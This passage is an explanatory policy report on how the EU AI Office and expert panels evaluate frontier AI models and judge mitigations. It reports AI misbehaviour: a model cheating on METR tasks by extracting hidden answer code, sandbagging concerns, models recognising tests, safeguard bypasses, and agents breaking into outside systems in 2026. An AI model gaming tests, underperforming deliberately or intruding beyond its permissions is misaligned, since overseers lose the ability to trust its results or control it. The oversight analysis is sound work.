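The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. The office may check whether a developer is meeting its duties if the information it has already demanded is not enough. It may also investigate the risks of a model classed as posing systemic risk, "in particular" after the panel has warned of a concrete risk.

On the compliance ground, the office has to ask for information first. It sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On the risk ground, the office needs neither a prior request nor an alert, so it can act on a news report or its own suspicions.

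However, the risk ground covers only models already in the class. If the panel warned of a concrete risk from a smaller model, the Commission would have to designate that model first or look for a breach of the lighter duties that apply to every general-purpose model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a developer could argue, as it could against an alert, that the Act does not cover a prototype.

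The office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation but does not need the Board's consent. National governments should therefore hear of every evaluation, though not necessarily of every alert.

A developer will usually know roughly what the experts are looking for before an evaluation begins. The office may first hold a structured dialogue about the developer's own tests and safeguards, and the Commission's request for access must state its purpose, its reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

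### What access the Commission can demand

The AI Act mentions access through APIs (interfaces through which other programs use a model), source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". The European Commission's regulation of July 2026 is much more specific. If experts had to find out whether a model can break into a copy of a hospital's network, they could use each kind of access differently:

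- Through an API, they could set the model to attack the network and count how often it succeeds.
- With the model's weights, they could retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses, and see what a criminal might achieve after removing the safeguards.
- By inspecting and changing the system's internal state during a test, they could look for signs that the model recognises the test, and check whether it behaves differently without them.
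- With access to the source code and the computers that run the model, they could check that its filters work as the developer describes.
- With the access that employees have, they could try versions and tools that the company does not offer to customers.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify taking the model's weights if it could answer its question through an API. The developer must make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the work.

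The Commission may also set minimum standards for speed and capacity. A developer that offered full access but a slow connection could leave the experts with a much less precise estimate of the model's success rate. If an attack on the hospital network takes six hours, the experts can make 50 attempts in twelve and a half days by running them one after another, or 500 if the developer lets them run ten at once. With 7 successes in 50 attempts, they could say only that the true success rate was probably between 7 and 26 percent. With 70 successes in 500 attempts, the range would shrink to between 11 and 17 percent.

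The Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Uuk supported the rule in the Future of Life Institute's comments on the draft, because a developer that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. For example, the developer might train the model on the experts' copy of the hospital network, and a second test would then measure what the model had memorised rather than its skill.

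But logs also protect the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists audit trails, which record who connected to a server and what they did, among the safeguards that make deep access acceptable. Without an audit trail, it would be hard to tell whether an expert had copied the weights. The Commission could keep its own records and show them to the developer only if something went wrong. The regulation neither requires nor forbids this.

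Article 92 and the regulation give experts access to a model and the systems around it, but no right to interview the staff who built it, though METR's reviewers learned a lot from interviews at Anthropic. The Commission can question a developer in the structured dialogue or demand documents separately, but the answers will probably come from the company's lawyers.

### Why depth and time matter

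Charnock and colleagues reviewed published evaluation reports, standards and research, and sorted access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with the reasoning it writes before answering. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the numbers inside the model and retrain it on data they choose. With white-box access, they can inspect and change everything inside it.

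Grey-box access can help evaluators detect rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. Evaluators who ask 200 times have an 82 percent chance of never seeing it, and they would need about 3,000 attempts to reduce that chance to 5 percent. With grey-box access, they could read the probability that the model assigns to that answer in a single run. This works only for answers they have already thought of, and they cannot list every way a model might attack a network.

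Charnock and colleagues also cite studies in which evaluators who modified a model's internals found dangerous abilities that had not shown up through questions alone. Modifying internals could help expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

Outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while the Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, according to the study, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious weaknesses. Deeper access also requires more time, since a team that gets a model's weights on Monday and has to report on Friday will hardly be able to use them. But a longer evaluation can delay a release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, so the experts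 may end up testing a version that nobody will use.

The study is a review and doesn't measure how much deeper access would have changed any particular result. Its evidence for white-box methods comes from models whose weights are public. In January 2026 the researchers knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model. Few outsiders therefore have practice using the kind of access the Commission can demand.

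METR's tests of OpenAI's models show the value and limits of better access. In April 2025, METR warned that its evaluation of the o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" (quoted in Uuk) and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results. That summer, it had more information for its evaluation of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

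By June 2026, OpenAI was also giving METR a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model without the usual guardrails. METR (2026) tried to estimate how many hours a skilled human would need for the software tasks that the model could complete half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 if it excluded them, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It had far better access than in 2025, but its estimate now depended on how it scored the cheating.

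METR also told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on private information. Developers have no such veto over mandated experts, who report to the Commission.

### How the Commission chooses its experts

The July regulation gives the Commission several ways to find mandated experts:

- It can publish an open call with selection criteria and appoint people who apply.
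- It can use such a call to build a standing list, and later pick from the list without a new procedure.
- It can appoint members of the EU panel directly.
- It can hire experts through the EU's ordinary procurement procedures.

The choice will often depend on speed. The Commission took almost a year to appoint panel members after opening its call. Even a much faster call for evaluators would help little if a model already on the market turned out to be dangerous. Until a standing list exists, panel members are the only experts the Commission can appoint without a selection procedure.

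Every expert the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must meet the same legal criteria as panel members, including independence from developers. To judge independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. Panel members face the same test, but the panel's rules set no such period for past contracts.

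The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before. The regulation does not specify whether this counts for or against the expert, and past appointments are an odd criterion for judging independence from developers. An expert with several appointments may be reliable, or may have come to depend on the Commission for work.

None of these ties automatically excludes an expert. A strict rule would exclude most of the people with relevant experience. For example, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, which is a contract with a developer, and Anthropic has let METR use its models for free. If any recent contract were enough to exclude an evaluator, the Commission could not use METR. It would be better to distinguish agreements that only give access from those that an evaluator needs for its income, and the regulation allows the Commission to do this.

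Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether they have, or have access to, proper information security procedures. The expert must maintain these throughout the appointment and comply with the AI Act's secrecy rules. These requirements will tend to favour organisations over individuals, because a professor working alone is unlikely to have anywhere safe to keep a model's weights. A panel member could instead work on the developer's or the Commission's computers.

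A developer that believes the experts chosen to test its model lack the required independence or competence can send the Commission "reasoned observations" saying so. The regulation does not suspend the evaluation in the meantime. The Commission may dismiss an expert if the developer's observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert lacks either, if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

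The high standard of proof makes it harder for developers to have a critical expert removed. However, the provision mistakenly refers to observations submitted under paragraph 4 of the article, which covers secrecy, when developers submit them under paragraph 5. A court would probably read the provision as intended, but an expert facing dismissal could use the mistake to contest the decision.

### What changed after the draft

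The Commission published its draft in March 2026. Uuk's comments for the Future of Life Institute, from April, supported most of it and recommended several changes. The final text kept the powers that the institute liked and made few of the changes:

| What the institute wanted | In the final regulation? |
|---|---|
| Access to weights, infrastructure and everything employees can use | Yes, as in the draft |
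| Power to have logging switched off | Yes, as in the draft |
| Declarations of interest from experts, covering close family | Yes |
| Publication of those declarations | No |
| No current ties to any developer, including research funding and free computing | Partly: experts must stay independent, but the listed ties do not exclude them automatically |
| Automatic exclusion for conflicts in the previous 12 months, from August 2028 | No |
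| A 12-month wait before experts can join a developer | No |
| Dismissal of experts who lose their independence | Partly: the Commission may dismiss them but does not have to |
| Access to the model both with and without its safeguards | Not by name |
| Longer evaluations for more complex and risky models | No |
| Emergency measures even after formal proceedings have begun | No |

The declarations of interest are the clearest improvement, since Uuk had pointed out that the draft did not require them. The text does not show whether the institute's comments caused the change.

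Experts may be able to get versions without safeguards even though no rule explicitly covers them. The regulation forbids constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and a filter that blocks every request for an attack would materially impede the hospital test. The Commission can also ask for whatever employees can use. A developer could still dispute both arguments, which an explicit rule would have prevented.

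The lack of a set duration is more worrying. The Commission decides how long each evaluation lasts, so it can give experts two months with a model if they need it. But if it is under pressure to decide quickly, it could also give them a week, and the experts would have no minimum to cite in asking for more time. The Code's 20 working days could easily have served as that minimum.

### Evaluators who work with developers

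Most outside testing of advanced models happens without the Commission's involvement. Developers that follow the Code of Practice may engage external evaluators of their choice to help assess systemic risks. An AI Office workshop in July 2026 covered how qualified and independent these evaluators should be. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) stated that the workshop did not concern the requirements for panel members or mandated experts.

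According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 organisations commented on a system for scoring evaluators. The scores would reflect evaluators' subject knowledge, testing skills and freedom from managerial, financial or operational influence by the developer. A low score would give the AI Office reason to doubt an evaluation that a developer relies on, and perhaps to order its own.

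The closest arrangement to a mandated evaluation is an embedded one, in which a developer gives independent evaluators, for an extended period, much the same access to models, staff and documents as its employees have. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model shortly before release come too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

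*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that embedded evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to let evaluators keep full editorial control. The letter would also bar evaluation organisations from doing other significant business with developers and from taking payment that depends on their findings.

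Practice is still some way behind. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which six evaluators will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for attempts by models to subvert the measures that control them. The agreement allows Apollo to explain the limits of its work publicly. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

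Embedded evaluators probably see more of a company's habits than mandated experts will, and they can notice a problem months before release. Mandated experts have the advantage when a developer does not want to cooperate. The two could work well together if the Commission ordered an evaluation when an embedded team reported that the company had refused it something important.

The AI Office plans a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November lists open questions such as how long evaluators should stay, when a developer may make cuts to their reports, and whether a regulator should grade them. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies.

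### Contractors who advise the AI Office

The AI Office also pays outside organisations for technical help. In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth €9 million in total. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) lists the subjects as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cybersecurity, loss of control, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks.

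FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN contract. Over three years, the group will run workshops on how attacks might happen, propose thresholds for concern, develop tests, try to break models' safeguards, and brief the Commission on new models and incidents, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026). Its partners include SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and EquiStamp, an American testing company.

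In late 2025, the Commission hired METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, to work on loss-of-control risk. The Irish Times article *‘You should freak out’* reported that METR and EquiStamp are to build tools that help officials judge the risk from powerful models.

These organisations are not mandated experts merely because the Commission pays them:

| | Mandated experts | Evaluators working with developers | AI Office contractors |
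|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Commission | Developer | Commission, through a tender |
| Access to a model | What the Commission demands by decision | What the developer agrees to | What is public or what a developer agrees to |
| Who gets the findings | Commission | Developer, and the public if the agreement allows | Commission |

The same organisation can hold more than one of these roles. METR advises the Commission on loss of control and has an agreement with OpenAI to assess it from the inside. The Commission could also appoint METR as a mandated expert, after considering these ties. METR would then know the subject and the company unusually well. But it might be using tools it built for the Commission to test a developer whose goodwill it needs for its other work. The Commission could reduce this problem by asking one organisation to build a test and another to run it.

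The contracts also overlap with the panel's tasks. They cover almost the same subjects as the panel's first work areas, and both the contractors and the panel are tasked with developing tests. The contractors' briefings on new risks also resemble the advice that the panel gives for free or for a modest fee. Some duplication is useful, because two teams that reach the same result independently are more convincing than one. But it is wasteful when neither team knows what the other is doing, or when 38 safety staff have to read two reports on the same question.

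The panel could avoid most of this waste by reviewing the contractors' tests instead of writing its own. Sixty part-time scientists are better placed to find flaws in a test than to build and maintain one. But a panel member who works for a contractor should not review that contractor's tests. The panel's ban on contracts with developers does not cover such ties, so the Commission would have to deal with them when it assigns the reviews.

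### Dividing the work on one model

If the panel warns that a new model can break into hospital networks, and the developer's documents do not show whether it can, the AI Office might decide to test the model. A sensible division of labour would be for the panel to define the question, mandated experts to run the tests, other panel members to review the method and interpret the result, and the office to decide what to do.

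The panel's question has to be narrow enough to test. For example, it could ask how often the model reaches patient records in a copy of a typical European hospital network without human help, both with and without the model's safeguards. It should ask the same about the previous year's best model, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. The panel should also define success before the test, because people who have seen the results can choose the scoring rule that gives the answer they want. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the result can depend on that rule.

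Martino Lena points out that developers' safety claims rest on choices about what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Access to a model does not reveal these choices, so the panel could ask the developer to explain them and then decide whether the mandated experts should choose differently.

The mandated experts would then decide what access they need and run the tests. They should be able to go back to the panel if the question proves flawed, for example because the model recognises the copied network as a test. They might find that the new model reaches the records in 70 of 500 attempts (14 percent) and last year's model in 10 of 500 (2 percent).

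That is a large difference, but it doesn't show how much danger hospitals are in. Panel members who did not take part in the testing would check whether the copied network resembled real ones and whether the experts had scored the attempts as agreed. They would also add evidence from outside the laboratory, such as how quickly hospitals install security updates. They might conclude that most hospitals had already fixed the weaknesses the model used, or that hundreds had not.

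The AI Office would have both reports when making its decision. It could disagree with the panel, but it would then be rejecting a written interpretation rather than just a percentage.

The main drawback is delay. The process takes seven weeks: one to frame the question, 20 working days for testing and two weeks for review. Anyone can keep using the model during that time. In an emergency, the office could start with a two-day test of the public version and leave the full evaluation for later. Dividing the work is also not worth the effort for simple questions, such as whether a filter works as the developer claims.

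### When panel members change roles

The rules partly support this division. Under Article 19(4) of the panel's regulation, three panel members advise on the measures once the office decides to act on an alert. An evaluation under Article 92 is one of these measures, so the three members should be able to help frame it. If the Commission evaluates a model without an alert, it does not have to involve the panel, though it can ask for the panel's advice.

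The harder cases arise when a panel member becomes a mandated expert. Article 7(4) of the European Commission's panel regulation requires the Commission to reassign a member's "currently assigned" panel task if testing a model could make the member less impartial in that task. A rapporteur who was advising on the hospital evaluation and then joined the testing team would probably have to give up the rapporteur role.

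The words "currently assigned" do not cover several situations. A member who drafts an alert on their own initiative has no assigned task, so Article 7(4) does not seem to apply if the Commission then appoints that member to test the model. The member would find it awkward to report that the model is not dangerous after just persuading 31 colleagues that it is. The independence test for mandated experts would not help, because it covers ties to developers but not an expert's stake in having been right.

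Article 7(4) also does not cover tasks that come after the test. When the Commission looks for someone to review the method, it must consider conflicts of interest, as it must for any panel task, and an official would presumably notice that a candidate had run the test. But no rule expressly forbids members from reviewing their own work or voting on an alert that is based on it.

A rule would fill the gap by barring anyone who tests a model from reviewing that test, voting on an alert about its results or advising on the measures that follow. The testers could still answer their colleagues' questions. The panel could put much of this into its rules of procedure if the secretariat agreed.

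Such a rule has two drawbacks. If three testers stood aside, their own warning would be harder to pass, because it would still need 31 votes. The panel may also run short of specialists. If it had eight experts on cyberattacks, and three tested the model while another three advised the office, only two would remain to review the test.

For both reasons, the Commission should normally look outside the panel for its testers. Panel members who review well are hard to replace with contractors, because much of their value comes from having no part in the test. The Commission should appoint them as testers only in emergencies or when nobody else has the necessary skill. To make this possible, it would ideally set up a standing list of outside experts before it needs them.

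### Whether the panel may see the results

The rules give the panel no clear right to see what mandated experts find. The panel's regulation allows the AI Office to show a rapporteur and two contributors the information a developer supplies after a request for assistance, though the office can refuse if it foresees a security problem. This provision does not cover an evaluation report, because the report comes from the Commission's own experts. A rapporteur and contributors could hardly advise on measures after an alert without reading the report, but Article 19(4) does not mention access to it.

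A panel member who takes part in the testing cannot tell colleagues about it, because mandated experts must keep sensitive information confidential and work for the Commission during the appointment. A member might therefore know that a model is more dangerous than the panel believes, but be unable to explain why when the panel discusses it.

However, no rule prevents the Commission from sharing the results. Panel members already have a duty of confidentiality, and the Commission could write into each expert's terms of appointment that a small group of panel reviewers will receive the full report. The other members could get a version without the trade secrets or the details that would help an attacker. This would take officials some time and slightly increase the risk of a leak.

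The Commission has a good reason to share the results with the panel even when it expects criticism. If a developer challenges a decision in court, its lawyers will look for weaknesses in the test, so it would be better for the Commission to hear about them from the panel first.

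## How panels judge and recommend mitigations

Once tests have shown that a model can break into hospital networks, the AI Office needs advice on what the developer should do. The developer could filter users' requests, check who its customers are, let outsiders audit the model or withhold it. Choosing between these measures is harder than identifying the risk, because testers need only one successful attack to prove that a model can carry one out, but they can't prove that a filter will stop the next attack, however many it has blocked.

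Suppose testers try 300 times to get past a filter and fail every time. The filter's true failure rate could still be about 1 percent, so if criminals made 100,000 similar attempts in a month, as many as 1,000 might succeed. Criminals also learn from their failures and share what works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) points out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. It cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use.

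A panel also has to estimate what would have happened without the measure. If no hospital suffers a serious attack in the year after a developer adds a filter, the filter may have worked, but hospitals may also have updated their software, or criminals may have switched to another model. The measure also has drawbacks. A filter that stops a model from writing attack code for criminals may also stop it from writing such code for a hospital's security staff, who need it to test their defences.

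### Questions to ask of any mitigation

A panel could ask six questions about every proposal:

- What exactly would the developer have to do?
- Which risk would this reduce, and at what point on the way to harm?
- How much would it add to the measures already in place?
- How could a developer, a criminal or the model itself defeat it?
- What would it cost, and who would pay?
- How would anyone notice that it had stopped working as models improved?

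An independent audit before release is one of the most popular proposals, but the term could mean a week of sending a model questions or two months with its weights and the staff who built it. A panel recommending an audit would have to specify the auditors' access, how much time they get and who chooses them. It would also have to specify what happens if they find a danger, because an audit doesn't make a model safer unless someone then delays, changes or withholds it.

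Audits are best at finding dangers that show up in a test, such as a model's ability to break into networks. They are less useful against slow harms, such as a gradual effect on elections, and they come too late to prevent accidents that happen while a developer is still using the model internally.

An audit can add much less than its detection rate suggests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that auditors find the danger in 60 percent of dangerous models, the developer acts on 80 percent of those findings, and its fix works 70 percent of the time. The audit would then lead to a successful fix for about a third of dangerous models (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.34). If the developer's own tests would have led to the same fix in half of these cases, the audit adds a successful fix for only about a sixth of dangerous models, though that could still be well worth having.

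A developer could defeat the audit by choosing a lenient auditor or submitting a different version from the one it later sells. The model could also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. According to Casper and Mindermann, Apollo Research saw so much test awareness in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend).

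The main drawback of an audit is probably the delay rather than the auditors' fee. If 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and auditors catch 6 of them but wrongly flag 10 percent of the safe ones, 9 of the 15 flagged models will be safe. Most delays would then affect harmless models, including some that hospitals could have used to find weaknesses in their own networks. Testing the flagged models a second time would reduce false alarms but take longer.

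The panel could test whether audits still work by asking a developer to plant a known weakness in a test model every few months and checking whether auditors find it. If their success rate fell from 60 to 20 percent, officials would know to rely on audits less. The panel could also put an expiry date on its advice, so that nobody cites an opinion about this year's models in defence of much stronger ones.

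Given these answers, a panel could reasonably recommend an audit with deep access and a fixed consequence for failure. The panel should not let an audit replace measures that work after release, such as monitoring for misuse.

### What 76 experts thought in 2024

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of experts on 27 measures. The researchers drew up a list from the literature and refined it after 15 people at a conference in California had rated 37 candidates. They then invited 303 experts to take the survey, and 76 completed it. Respondents rated how well they expected each measure to reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work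 best in combination.

The researchers singled out eight measures that did well on both counts. The percentages are the lowest and highest shares of experts, across the four risks, who agreed that a measure would be effective:

| Measure | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
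| Outside review of the developer's testing | 63–83% |
| Independent audit before release | 62–87% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |
| Filtering of users' requests and the model's answers | 51–84% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts included independent audits in the ten measures they chose. In their comments, several compared incident reporting with aviation's system and wanted it to cover near misses, though one warned that it could produce more information than anyone could use. The experts rarely called a measure technically infeasible. They had the most doubts about checking customers' identities, which 9 percent, or about seven people, thought was not yet feasible.

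These figures reflect opinions, which the survey's design made more favourable. Respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. These assumptions remove most of the difficulties a panel has to consider. The survey also left out costs, and Uuk and colleagues warn that someone who thinks a measure would work does not necessarily want governments to adopt it.

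The sample was also small, with 76 respondents, and it underrepresented industry. About six respondents (8 percent) worked there, compared with 17 percent of those invited. Another 29 people started the survey but did not finish it. Even if the sample had been random, each percentage in the table would have a margin of error of roughly six to eleven points, so small differences in rank mean little. The lead researcher works for the Future of Life Institute, which has pressed the European Commission for stricter rules.

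A more serious gap for the EU panel is that the survey's four risks did not include loss of control, one of the panel's first work areas. Incident reporting may also help with that risk, but the experts did not rate it for that purpose. They answered in August 2024, when the leading models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 and few people had to worry about models recognising that they were being tested for safety.

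Later work supports the experts' priorities more than their confidence. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the control of AI. Four of them correspond to measures near the top of the survey: independent verification, safety evidence before release, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Like the survey, however, the report is opinion, and partly from politicians. Casper and Mindermann describe AI auditing as still immature, and doubt that current tests can rule out a dangerous capability. The survey's respondents had to imagine a well-run audit, so this does not contradict them, but it shows how far practice is from what they imagined.

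Experiments could provide better evidence. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people complete a task with and without an AI model. A third group, using the model with its safeguards on, would test the safeguards too. Suppose each group has 100 volunteers, and 5 break into a copied hospital network without a model, 30 with an unprotected model, and 12 with a protected one. The safeguards would have prevented 18 of the 25 extra break-ins, or 72 percent. This would be weak evidence of what a criminal gang could do with months to spend, and nobody can run such an experiment on a rare catastrophe. But a panel could compare the measured effect with the cost of the safeguards.

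### How advice becomes an obligation

The EU panel can advise on mitigations but cannot impose them. Only the Commission can do that, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the official online text, allows it to ask developers for three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties of developers of general-purpose models;
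- mitigations, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The Act calls these requests, but a developer that refuses one can face a fine.

The first item in Article 93 does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission therefore seems to need an evaluation before it can demand a particular mitigation, however persuasive the panel's advice. The third item has no such condition, so, read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission withdraw a model without evaluating it, even though it could not demand a better filter on the same basis. In practice, the Commission would struggle to show that withdrawal was necessary without having examined whether a milder measure would be enough.

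A developer can avoid a formal request by offering commitments. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue before the Commission requests a measure. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers mitigations during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". This could be much faster than waiting for a full evaluation, which Article 93 does not require for commitments. But the developer writes the first draft of the commitments, and officials eager to close a case may accept inadequate mitigations.

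A promise to "strengthen safeguards against cyberattacks" would be almost impossible to enforce, so the panel could be especially useful at this point by suggesting a more specific one. For example, the developer could promise to keep the model's success rate in attacks on copied hospital networks at or below 2 percent, the level of the previous year's model in the earlier example. The developer would retest the model every three months and after each major update, and switch off the relevant functions if the rate exceeded the limit. The testers would have to keep changing the networks so that the developer couldn't train the model to fail on known ones. Article 93 contains no rule on reopening a case, so the commitment should include a date for review.

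Article 93 does not give the panel a role in any of this. When the AI Office acts on an alert, three members advise on measures. Otherwise, the office can choose whether to ask for advice. Members can also write an opinion without being asked. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the panel publishes its recommendations and opinions, so outsiders could compare the advice with what the European Commission did. They have nothing to compare yet, as the Commission's account of the panel's November 2026 meeting mentions neither advice on mitigations nor a measure under Article 93.

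Some of the best mitigations may be beyond the reach of Article 93, because it applies only to developers. For example, installing security updates faster could protect hospitals from attacks that use any model, including those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, but the Commission cannot order a hospital to do this under Article 93. The panel should still recommend such a measure if it would work better than adding another filter to a model, and leave the AI Office to pass the advice to whoever can act on it.

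### What two groups recommended in 2026

Two expert documents from 2026 show how hard it is to be specific and also recommend policy. The *Singapore Consensus*, published in July, came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May. The document had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Huawei, and an official from the EU AI Office. In November, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, which both advise the European Commission, issued a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, 2026).

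| Subject | Singapore Consensus | Joint statement (abstract) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Develop tests that work even if a model recognises them | Expand Europe's capacity to evaluate AI independently of developers |
| Biological weapons | Measure how much models help attackers; filter training data; screen orders for synthetic DNA | No specific measure |
| Incidents | Share reports of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents | Report incidents and learn from failures and near misses |
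| Pace of release | Study mental-health effects through gradual release, as in clinical trials | Require stronger testing and oversight for risky, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses |
| Law | Outside its scope | Enforce the AI Act and avoid weakening existing legislation |

The Singapore document is far more specific, but mostly about research. Casper and Mindermann, two of its lead writers, call it "not a policy document". For example, it calls for research on practical thresholds for unacceptable risk but doesn't propose one. Its focus on research may be why so many competitors could agree on it. A company can support research into a threshold without accepting that its next model has crossed one. The document also describes a shared research agenda as requiring participants to give up little or no competitive advantage. A companion report on AI agents comes closer to practical advice.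 Its ten principles include giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

The two European groups were willing to address policy, but the abstract of their statement sets no threshold for a "high-risk" use and no minimum length for a test. It also leaves "human oversight" vague. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from a Texan non-profit, describes a hypothetical housing clerk who supervises an AI tool that ranks applicants. The clerk can change any ranking but has 40 minutes to check 200 names, or 12 seconds for each. The employer could truthfully claim that a human oversees the tool, although the clerk would catch very little.

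Neither document would help the AI Office much in deciding what to demand from the developer of a model that attacks hospitals. The Singapore document is a better guide to what the office should find out first, and the joint statement gives the office political support for being strict.

### Whether scientists should recommend anything

One argument for only describing options is that scientists' training does not equip them to choose between them. Scientists can estimate that a month-long audit would prevent a sixth of dangerous releases, but whether that is worth a month's delay for everyone else is outside their expertise. If they make that decision anyway, governments that dislike it may stop trusting the estimate. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls the relationship between scientists and governments a "fragile equilibrium" in the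 Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence, and an institution that fails to balance these needs loses its authority. The UN panel's mandate rules out prescribing policy in an attempt to keep that balance.

Some ethics advisers take a similar view of their own work. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *From Ethical Analysis to Policy Impact* (2026) reports that Nils-Eric Sahlin, vice-chair of the European Group on Ethics, favours a "humble Socratic approach" in which advisers admit what they do not know and help officials understand the question. But Sahlin also argues that policy advice always involves values, and that advisers should be open about theirs. This weakens the case for pure description, because scientists make value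 judgements when they choose which options to list and which drawbacks to count. Sahlin's own group also went beyond description in its joint statement on AI.

The practical argument for recommending specific mitigations is that officials have to choose something, and they will hear from developers which options developers prefer. If a panel lists eight options without a preference, officials may choose the cheapest, or the one they already favoured, and cite the panel's report in support.

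A recommendation can be easy to ignore, especially if it is vague. A government can agree that Europe needs more capacity to evaluate AI and then do almost nothing, and nobody can prove that it rejected the advice. An estimate that a cheaper filter would let through five times as many attacks is harder to dismiss, even if the scientists don't recommend either filter.

Panels could keep the value judgement visible by making their advice conditional. The EU panel might advise that if the Commission wants the new model to pose no more danger to hospitals than last year's, it should require both an audit and continuous monitoring, which would cause a month's delay. If the Commission would accept twice the danger, monitoring alone might be enough. Members who disagreed with the estimates could publish their own.

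This approach would suit both panels, but the EU panel should go further and state which measure it would choose. The UN panel serves governments that have not agreed on how much risk to accept, so it could lose the trust of those that disagree if it recommended a single measure. EU law already requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, so advice on how to do that is much closer to ordinary technical work. The Commission could still choose a weaker measure, but it would know how much extra risk it was accepting.

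## How the panels responded to the loss-of-control incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Google then reported that their models had also entered outside organisations' systems during tests. Both panels were already in office, so the incidents are a first test of whether and how quickly they can find a loss-of-control risk, and with what information. Neither panel found this risk, but the UN panel published an analysis two months after OpenAI disclosed its incident, and the EU panel later helped the Commission write questions to the companies.

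### What the agents did

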